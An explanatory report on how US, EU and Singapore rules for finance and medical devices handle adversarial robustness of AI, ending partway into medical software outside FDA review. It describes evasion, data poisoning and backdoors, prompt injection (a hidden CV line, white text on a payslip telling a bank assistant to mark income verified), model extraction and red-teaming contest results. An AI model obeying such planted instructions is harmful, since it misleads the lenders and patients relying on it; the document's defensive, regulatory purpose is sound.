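# Adversarial robustness rules for AI in finance, health and defence: how they differ, what the differences cost, and how they could be aligned

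## What is adversarial robustness, and what can a rule demand of it?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A system can be reliable in ordinary use and still lack this robustness, because an attacker looks for the errors it makes. For example, a fraud detector that misses one bad payment in a hundred may serve a bank well for years, until a thief works out what the missed payments have in common and sends only payments like those.

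*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, published in March 2025, of the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It traces the problem from 2004, when researchers learned to evade the simple statistical models in spam filters, to 2013, when two groups independently found a general method for fooling neural networks. It sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive AI, which classifies or scores, and generative AI, which produces text or images), by the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

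### Five ways to attack an AI system

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The change may be too small for a person to see, or it may be crude. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to check benefit claimants, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Banks that let customers open accounts by selfie are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

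In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves to make it behave as the attacker wants. A hospital assistant that answers questions from a library of clinical guidelines is an obvious target. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single planted document was enough to steer the answers of this kind of system. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, where the model works normally until a chosen pattern appears in the input, so a scan reader with a backdoor can pass every test on ordinary scans.

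In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text or images that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Similarly, a loan applicant could hide white text on a white payslip, telling the bank's AI assistant to record the income as verified. A user can also type hostile instructions directly, which is usually called a jailbreak when the aim is to get the model to ignore its own restrictions.

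In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and using them to reconstruct it or train an imitation. An army that captured an enemy drone could copy its target-recognition software this way, then test camouflage on the copy for as long as it liked without being observed. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. Researchers once used this to get past the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training and studying a shadow model.

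Attacks on confidentiality expose information that a system has learned from or can access. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients of its HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was included effectively reveals their diagnosis. If a language model is connected to patient files, an attacker may get the files more directly by injecting an instruction to send them out.

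### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

In all five cases the AI system is the target. Attackers can also use AI as a tool, to search a bank's payment server for flaws or to write convincing phishing emails. The defences against this are mostly ordinary computer security, such as quick patching and tight access control. Many of the 2026 rules labelled "AI cyber risk" address this use of AI, so a hospital could comply fully with such a rule without ever testing whether its own scan-reading AI can be fooled.

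The draft NIST profile by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it sets separate priorities for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. These subjects overlap in the case of agents, systems in which a language model operates other software, because anyone who hijacks a bank's agent by prompt injection can use every tool the agent has.

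### Measuring resistance

For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the standard measure is robust accuracy: accuracy under the worst permitted change to each input. Take a set of test cases, each an input x with its correct label y, and let S(x) be all the versions of x that the attacker may produce, including x itself. Then, for a model f:

robust accuracy = share of cases (x, y) in which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

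Robust accuracy counts a case as correct only if the model answers it correctly and no permitted alteration flips the answer. As an invented example, suppose a hospital's model reads 950 of 1,000 chest scans correctly, but for 400 of those, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1% can flip the answer. The model's accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. The two figures would be equal if the attacker could change nothing, while robust accuracy would be zero if the attacker could substitute any scan, for any model that doesn't give every scan the same answer.

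Nobody can try every member of S(x). Testers search for the worst change with an attack algorithm, so the robustness they report is an upper limit, and a better search may lower it. A few methods give a proven lower limit. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer, which guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Vassilev and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only some inputs and that the method reduces accuracy.

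Language models have no such well-defined set of permitted changes, because an attacker can write anything. Testers therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

Both numbers depend on a threat model, a statement of what the testers assume an attacker wants, knows and can do. Threat models range from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. The number of attempts matters as much. Suppose an injection against a bank's document assistant succeeds 1% of the time, which the supplier could truthfully advertise as 99% resistance. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At a 20% success rate per attempt, that probability rises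 to 99.999%.

Repeated attacks on a real model are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures that the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Independent attempts would have reached about the same rate after only eight tries, so the model must have resisted every attempt in some test cases. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 therefore depends on the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

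The choice of attacks can change the measured result even more. In the month-long contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made 1.8 million injection attempts on agents built on 22 leading models, and a little over 60,000 succeeded, about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark, a fixed set of test attacks, from the contest material. Its success rate was close to 100% against every agent they tested.

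### Why a rule cannot demand immunity

No known defence stops all attacks. For prompt injection, the reason is how language models work. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained this in December 2025 by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database has separate channels for commands and data, and a properly written query keeps the two apart. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text that contains both. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but they can't enforce a boundary that the model doesn't have. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully curable, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the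 remaining risk.

Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments on a small model. Defences that let few fixed attacks through failed to stop up to 50% once the attacker could watch the results and revise.

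Even the strongest AI models can be broken, though doing so is harder. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was broken at least once, some far more often than others, and attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Anthropic calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of its later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and gains from alarming figures, but the sources with less to gain agree that some attacks succeed.

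*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine differently defended systems against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the filter had a narrow job, because its developers knew which secrets it had to catch. No comparable filter can recognise every bad loan decision or wrong diagnosis.

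A rule can instead aim to limit the damage when the model fails, as the filter illustrates. David C recommends safeguards of this type. One is that, while a model reads text from an outside party, it should have no more powers than that party would have. The bank's assistant could then summarise the doctored payslip but could not approve the loan.

A rule that required systems to resist every attack would in practice either ban them or reward weak testing, because the easiest way to report that no attack succeeded is to test only with weak attacks.

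### What a rule can fix

That leaves five things a robustness rule can settle. The sample clauses here are invented, for a bank's document assistant.

| What the rule fixes | A clause of that type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to consider attacks | "The firm shall assess the risk of deliberate manipulation." | Which attacks, and how seriously |
| A named list of attacks | "The assessment shall cover data poisoning and prompt injection." | How hard to try each one |
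| A test method | "Testers shall know the defences and may revise each attack 200 times." | What result is good enough |
| A pass mark | "Attackers shall succeed in no more than 2 of 100 scenarios." | What happens after the next update |
| Evidence for an outsider | "The firm shall give its supervisor the full test records." | Whether the records show anything worth having |

A rule may contain any combination of these, but some combinations are weak. A pass mark means little without a test method, as the 3% and near-100% figures above show. A pass mark also needs a sample size. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

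Lists and methods go out of date. The term prompt injection dates from 2022, so a list that a regulator drew up in 2021 is unlikely to have included it. Fixed tests go out of date faster. When NIST staff tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, it resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when they wrote new attacks for it. A rule can avoid this problem by specifying the procedure and letting testers choose the attacks. NIST is working on a similar approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that organisations would use to build their own tests. However, two hospitals that follow the method faithfully may get results that can't be compared.

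Evidence that outsiders can use matters most to those who buy or supervise a system they did not build. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of research on AI governance, propose that adaptive attackers test high-risk systems before use, and that purchasers and certifiers draw on the results. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise want measurable baselines, audit protocols and shared terms. They disclose that some of them work for a company that sells such audits.

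### What force a rule can have

Any of the five can appear in a binding or a non-binding text. Statutes and the regulations made under them are law, and breaking them can bring a penalty. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of good practice. It is not binding, but a bank that ignores it can expect questions from examiners at its next examination. A contract clause binds only the parties, who can enforce it in court or end the contract. A voluntary standard becomes binding only when a law or contract requires it.

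The NIST taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that it has no force of law. A hospital could still make it binding on a supplier through a purchase contract that requires testing against every applicable attack in the taxonomy. Voluntary standards can also gain legal effect under European law, where following certain officially cited standards creates a legal presumption of compliance. The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 is a candidate for this status.

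A rule's legal force and its precision therefore vary independently. A statute can require every hospital in a country only to consider attacks, while the contract for a single drone specifies the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the pass mark.

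## What must banks and other financial firms do?

Banks have used statistical models for decades to score borrowers and catch fraud. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. From 2011 the main US text was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on "model risk". On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

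Model risk is the financial harm that a bank may suffer by acting on a model's output. The three agencies describe how a well-run bank limits this risk. Developers state what the model is for and test it, for example on data not used to build it. Independent experts check its assumptions, normally before the bank first uses it. The bank then compares the model's output with what happened, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if the two diverge. These checks should be more thorough for models that matter more to the bank.

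The agencies never mention deliberate attack in the sections on development, validation, monitoring and governance. They list changes that can worsen a model's performance, such as new products, different clients and shifting markets, but do not include attempts to fool the model. They also warn that a sound model can be risky if "misapplied or misused", which in context seems to mean a bank using its own model for the wrong purpose.

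Ordinary checks may reveal an attack only after it has worked. Suppose a fraud detector catches 95% of the fraudulent payments in past records. Thieves then discover a type of payment that always gets through, and a fifth of all attempted fraud switches to it. The detector still catches 95% of the other four-fifths, so it now catches 76% of the total. A bank that follows SR 26-2 will notice the drop when it compares the detector's output with confirmed fraud, after the money has gone. A test of robust accuracy might have revealed the weakness beforehand, if the bank's experts had thought to run one.

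Models bought from vendors are harder to test. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still consider checking the product an important part of managing model risk. Without the code, a bank's testers are largely limited to black-box attacks.

### Which banks, and which models?

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. The OCC (2026) says its version applies to all community banks, subject to those limits.

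A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional fraud detector but not the same bank's language-model assistant that reads loan applicants' payslips, even though anyone who can upload a payslip can attempt a prompt injection. For excluded systems, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

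### What if a bank ignores the guidance?

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. "Unsafe or unsound" is a general standard in US banking law that lets supervisors act against imprudent conduct that endangers a bank, even if it breaks no specific rule.

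The OCC has separately narrowed the use of its most common formal criticism, the Matter Requiring Attention. According to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies*, examiners may issue one only for practices that meet defined criteria, and must tailor it to factors related to financial risk. A bank that has never tested its payslip assistant against attacks, and has lost no money through it, therefore seems unlikely to receive one. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator argued that such limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

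In practice, guidance can carry more weight than its name suggests. A commentator in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the old SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Examiners also ask questions that no document requires. In June, The Daily Record (2026) quoted unnamed sources who said that AI comes up in every bank examination, but that regulators were not yet being prescriptive and wanted to understand how banks use it.

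### The dispute over leaving out generative AI

The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic models because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these models, and the OCC said they would do so "in the near future". There are also arguments against strict guidance. The commentator in American Banker accepts that applying the old framework rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption. A second American Banker commentary, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, presents the change as a recognition that a bank also takes a risk by not using models.

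Critics object to the gap this exclusion leaves. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) complains that the agencies removed generative AI from the rulebook just as banks were building it into lending and trading, and gave no timeline for the promised request. The first American Banker commentator thinks the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but objects that it put nothing in its place and that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its generative AI. The bank will then have to defend its answer without knowing what the examiner considers adequate.

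Rapid change is a good reason to avoid a fixed list of attacks, but a weaker reason to leave out testing. The agencies could have asked banks to have independent testers attack important systems before launch and after major updates, using methods the testers chose.

The regulators did know about the threat. In spring 2026, an OCC risk report listed data poisoning and cybersecurity threats among the problems of more advanced AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC report also noted that the industry's methods for validating such systems were still developing.

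### What OCC examiners may ask

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework therefore covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

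The new framework is also the closest replacement for what SR 26-2 left out. The OCC notes that the April principles already apply to non-generative models, so the new framework applies more to generative and agentic ones. Its sixteen components include cybersecurity, testing, data governance and vendor risk.

The cybersecurity component covers attacks on AI as well as attacks that use it. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, says a bank's security controls may extend to the integrity of its data and models, which data poisoning damages. A bank may also treat an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to get in. This is relevant to prompt injection, which can do more damage the more an agent is allowed to do.

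The OCC applies the same logic to risk tiers. It suggests that a system's classification may depend less on technical sophistication than on the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much power to act the bank has given the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

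However, this approach makes it easy to miss a system's exposure to attackers. Morrison Foerster lists factors that a bank might consider, including reversibility, customer impact, data sensitivity, the scope of permissions and provenance, meaning where something came from. Two assistants with identical powers could receive the same rating on most of these factors even if one reads records written by bank staff and the other reads files uploaded by strangers, which makes the second far easier to attack. A careful examiner might raise the difference under provenance.

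The framework does not fix how much testing firms must do. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use case is. The monitoring component is more specific. It covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which is useful because an injection that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is easy to miss in an average.

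None of this binds a bank. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The law firm's summary presents almost every suggestion as something a bank "may" do. A sensible bank will still read the framework, since it shows what an examiner might ask. The OCC intends to update it regularly, which partly answers the argument that AI changes too fast for written guidance.

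### State examiners

Many US banks have a state charter, and a state agency examines them alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions that examiners may ask about AI, a list of documents they may request and risk tiers they may use.

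The playbook could matter most for small banks, which make up most of the state-supervised group and fall well below the $30 billion line in SR 26-2. A small bank is more likely to buy its AI than to build it. If an examiner asks for evidence of attack testing, the bank will need to get it from the vendor, which may not give much priority to a request from one small customer. Like the OCC framework, the playbook is a tool that examiners may use, and it does not by itself require a bank to run a test.

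### A voluntary framework with 230 objectives

In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon of AI terms. Both came from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between government and industry. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reported that the framework contains 230 control objectives covering the life of an AI system, and that inconsistent terms and generic guidelines had made it harder for banks to defend against new cyber threats.

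A firm first works out how far it has adopted AI. The framework has four stages of adoption (initial, minimal, evolving and embedded), and more of its 230 objectives apply at each successive stage, so a credit union with one chatbot does not have to work through them all. But the stage of adoption is an imperfect guide to exposure to attack. A lender whose first AI system reads documents from the public may be at an early stage and still be an attractive target.

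A control objective describes a result, and the firm decides how to achieve it. An invented example for data poisoning is "The firm protects training data from unauthorised changes." A bank could meet that objective by restricting who can edit the data. This is worth doing, but the bank could do it without ever planting bad records in a copy of the data to see whether its checks catch them or how far the model's behaviour shifts. Such an objective goes further than SR 26-2 because it identifies the attack, but the bank would still need a test method and a measure of success to learn how well the model resists.

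The lexicon may also help examiners. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes it as a way for executives and the managers in charge of risk, compliance and IT to use the same words, including when they question vendors, and identifies examiners as a second audience. Shared definitions can prevent misunderstandings such as a bank asking for "robustness testing" and receiving a report on ordinary accuracy.

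### The binding US rules are about customer data

US financial firms have enforceable security duties under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Federal standards under the Act require banks to run an information security programme, protect customer information against anticipated threats and regularly test their key controls. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule places similar duties on many firms that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. All but the smallest of these firms must either monitor their systems continuously or carry out a yearly penetration test, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would.

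These duties cover some attacks on AI. They apply, for example, if a prompt injection could make a lender's assistant send out other customers' files, because that exposes customer information. They fit evasion less well, because a thief who designs a payment to get past a fraud detector may not see or change any customer's data. A firm could therefore protect its records well and still have a detector that is easy to fool.

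### Europe tests live systems

The European Union, by contrast, has a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since 17 January 2025 it has applied to about twenty types of financial firm, including banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and crypto-asset service providers. DORA covers computer systems in general, and its articles on testing do not mention AI.

Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to have a testing programme and to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. A function is critical or important if its disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. Article 25's examples of suitable tests include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests.

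Article 26 adds a harder exercise for firms that their authorities select, usually large or systemically important ones. At least every three years, these firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The firm proposes which critical functions and systems to include, and the authority approves the scope.
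2. Specialists study who is likely to attack the firm, and how, and draw up scenarios.
3. Testers attack for at least twelve weeks, while only a small group inside the firm knows that the test is happening.
4. The firm reports the findings to the authority with a plan to fix them, and the authority certifies that the test met the requirements.

The first two steps determine whether such a test includes an AI model. DORA's definition of a technology asset covers AI models because they are software. If a bank treats lending as a critical function and uses a payslip assistant to support it, testers could submit a doctored payslip and try to reach the loan system through the assistant. But if the scenarios describe only stolen passwords and ransomware, testers may never try to attack the assistant.

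Even a test that includes the assistant will not produce the kind of measurements described in the previous section. Penetration testers look for one route to their target, so once an injection works, they have no need to repeat it hundreds of times to estimate an attack success rate. They are also unlikely to poison the training data of a live fraud model, because that could damage the bank. And a supplier may replace the underlying model several times in the three years between tests.

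DORA nevertheless gives supervisors more than any of the US texts on AI does, because it requires testing by skilled attackers and lets the authority see what they found. A supervisor could press for AI to be included when approving the scope of a test, without waiting for a new law. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring of individuals, which it treats as a high-risk use.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also told banks in 2026 to fix gaps by 31 October. The demand seems to concern attacks that use AI more than attacks on banks' own AI systems. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes US and European regulators as scrutinising AI agents, cybersecurity safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. Safeguards and recovery plans protect a bank's whole network from intruders, including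 those who use AI to find flaws faster. The regulators' interest in agents could extend to prompt injection, which is an attack on the AI itself. Still, a bank could patch its servers and rehearse its recovery by the deadline without finding out whether a customer's document can mislead its AI assistant.

### Singapore includes generative AI

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk for consultation. They cover all financial institutions and all AI, including generative AI and AI agents, with expectations that vary by size and risk. Under the draft, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The firm would then base its controls over data, testing, cybersecurity, suppliers and monitoring on that rating.

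The Authority's July 2024 paper on the cyber risks of generative AI had already discussed both attacks that use AI, including deepfakes and AI-written phishing, and the manipulation of models that financial firms run themselves.

Because the technology is changing fast, which is the reason the US agencies gave for waiting, the draft describes areas of control in general terms. It does not specify how many attacks a firm should attempt or what result is good enough. Guidelines in Singapore are not law, and breaching one brings no fine, but the Authority may consider a firm's observance of them when it assesses the firm's risk. The US agencies, by contrast, have said they will not criticise a firm merely for departing from SR 26-2.

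## What must makers and users of medical AI do?

In US health care, the security duties that bear most directly on AI apply to a product, the medical device, and fall on the company that wants to sell it, whereas bank rules apply to a type of institution. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must usually authorise a new AI device before it goes on the market, so its reviewers can demand evidence first. No US banking regulator vets fraud detectors in this way. However, software outside the legal definition of a device avoids FDA review, even if a hospital relies on it every day.

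Software is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and no statutory exception applies. A model that looks for tumours in chest scans is a device.

### What the statute requires

Congress added section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) to the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. It covers anyone who asks the FDA to authorise a "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA may exempt types of device by publishing a list.

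The applicant must:

- file a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including those that outside researchers report;
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches, as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities and on a regular cycle for lesser ones;
- file a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components;
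- meet any further security requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

These duties are binding, and the FDA can keep a device off the market if the evidence is inadequate. But Congress wrote them in terms that suit ordinary software. If tiny changes to a scan can flip a model's answer, there is no faulty line of code to patch, and the maker may have to retrain the whole model and test it again. A software bill of materials lists the programming libraries the developers used, but it need not list the training data, which an attacker would tamper with to poison the model.

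The duties in section 524B also depend on the maker applying to the FDA for authorisation. A scan reader that the FDA authorised in 2021 is not covered until its maker needs a new authorisation for a modified version.

### The final guidance of February 2026

The FDA issued its recommendations in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) on 3 February. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), this was a "Level 2" revision, a category for minor changes and clarifications. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out that the recommendations are non-binding and mandate no specific technical measures. A company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

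The FDA interprets the statute broadly. It considers any device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, whether or not the maker intended it to be connected.

Some of the FDA's reasoning applies well to attacks on AI. The FDA tells makers to assess security risks separately from safety risks, and to judge them by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past data cannot show how likely a deliberate attack is. In the FDA's example, a software fault that appears only occasionally in normal use may be acceptable until an attacker learns to trigger it continuously. The same reasoning applies to an AI tool that misreads one scan in a thousand. The US bank agencies' guidance on model risk contains nothing comparable.

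The FDA also recommends that makers' threat models assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay the data on it. Such an attacker could carry out an evasion attack by changing a scan on its way from the scanner to the model. The FDA's main remedy is cryptographic authentication. The scanner attaches a digital signature to each image, and the device rejects any image that has changed since. The FDA notes that authentication verifies the integrity of data but not its validity, so it defeats an attacker on the network but not one who alters the image before the scanner signs it or who poisoned the training data.

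The FDA recommends several kinds of testing evidence, including results from fuzz testing, which feeds a device malformed or unexpected data to see whether it handles them correctly, and penetration testing. For penetration tests, makers should report the testers' independence and expertise, the test's scope and length, the methods and the findings. The FDA also wants makers to keep testing after release, for example once a year.

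The FDA's list of tests mentions robustness next to malformed inputs. But an adversarial example is usually a valid image file with pixel values in the normal range, so an AI that reads scans could pass its fuzz tests and still be easy to fool.

The FDA mentions AI only once in the guidance, to say that the general security objectives may apply to devices that contain AI. It does not mention data poisoning or evasion. It also says that changing an algorithm without changing the software's structure or connections is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it lets makers file much less for such changes. This makes sense for conventional software, but retraining a scan reader on new data may lower the model's robust accuracy or let in a backdoor without changing the software's structure. The FDA does say that it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

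### The draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA had already addressed attacks on AI more directly in a 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which lists seven AI risks that attackers could create or worsen.

| Risk | What an attacker could do, according to the FDA |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Insert fake or altered data, with possible effects on diagnosis |
| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged or altered data to infer details of a model or copy it |
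| Model evasion | Craft inputs that the model misclassifies |
| Data leakage | Gain access to sensitive training data or to data the model is processing |
| Overfitting | Make the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data |
| Model bias | Manipulate training data to create biases, or exploit existing ones |
| Performance drift | Gradually shift the data so that the model becomes less accurate |

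Poisoning could produce any of the last three of the seven entries on the FDA's list, but these effects can also have innocent causes. The list omits prompt injection. The FDA says the list is incomplete, so a reviewer could still raise prompt injection, but a maker that worked through the seven entries would not be reminded to test for it.

Under the draft, a maker would add AI-specific risks to its threat model and risk assessment, and describe how it prevents data leaks, for example through access controls and encryption. It would also explain how its security testing suits the model's risks. That testing would include at least fuzz and penetration testing. The request for an explanation could matter more than the two named tests, because a maker would find it hard to justify a test plan with no adversarial examples for a model that reads scans.

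To defend against evasion, the FDA also recommends strict checks on inputs and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. It warns that adversarial training can make a model less accurate and asks makers to explain how they handled the trade-off. A cancer detector that resists rare attacks but misses more tumours in ordinary scans could harm more patients than it protects.

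Of the five things a robustness rule can settle, the draft includes a list of attacks and a request for evidence. It has no pass mark and barely any test method. The FDA does not say what testers should know about the model, how many attempts they should make or what attack success rate would be too high.

The draft also has a chapter on monitoring devices after release, where the FDA lists causes of declining performance, including changes in patients, shifts in input data, corruption in the data pipeline and changes in how people use the device. It does not list deliberate attacks there, although attackers could cause two of these four problems.

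As of December 2026, this document still appears to be a draft. The FDA put finishing it on the "B-list" for fiscal 2026, the lower of two priority levels. In April, according to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre, Michelle Tarver, said the centre planned to issue a final version. The fiscal year ended on 30 September without any sign of one. Two days later, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the priorities for fiscal 2027.

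Rules for devices that use generative AI are at an even earlier stage. On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess, test and monitor these devices. It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's idea of rating a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither factor measures how easily a stranger can feed text or images to the model. The US bank examiners' new framework has much the same weakness.

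### What reviewers already ask

Makers may face stricter demands in practice than the final guidance suggests. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, lawyers at Hogan Lovells report a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning. They write that companies are often surprised by the depth of the questions, particularly when a product has no internet connection and only a single USB port.

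The lawyers link the increase to the 2025 draft and to a technical report, CR515:2025, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. The report covers security problems specific to devices that use machine learning and describes 15 types of threat, including poisoning, evasion, attempts to extract training data, tampering with a model's outputs and compromised machine-learning libraries. It also matches defences to each stage of a model's life. The FDA has recognised the report, so makers can cite it in applications, but they do not have to follow it.

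Hogan Lovells, which advises device companies, gives no figures, so the size of the increase is unknown. Its account is plausible, though, because section 524B lets the FDA require whatever information it needs to check that a cyber device meets the statute. A reviewer can therefore ask how a company protected its training data before the guidance is final.

The maker has to guess what answer will be good enough for the FDA reviewer, just as a US bank does with its examiner. The reviewer can delay a sale, though, while the examiner usually looks at a system already in use.

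Hospitals may learn little from the exchange. The FDA recommends that makers give users a software bill of materials and instructions for secure set-up. Its 2025 draft also recommends a public summary of each AI device that covers the type of model, the data behind it and how the maker will update it, but does not list the results of attack tests among the contents.

### Medical software that is not a device

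Many of the AI tools in a hospital never go through this process. There are four main groups.

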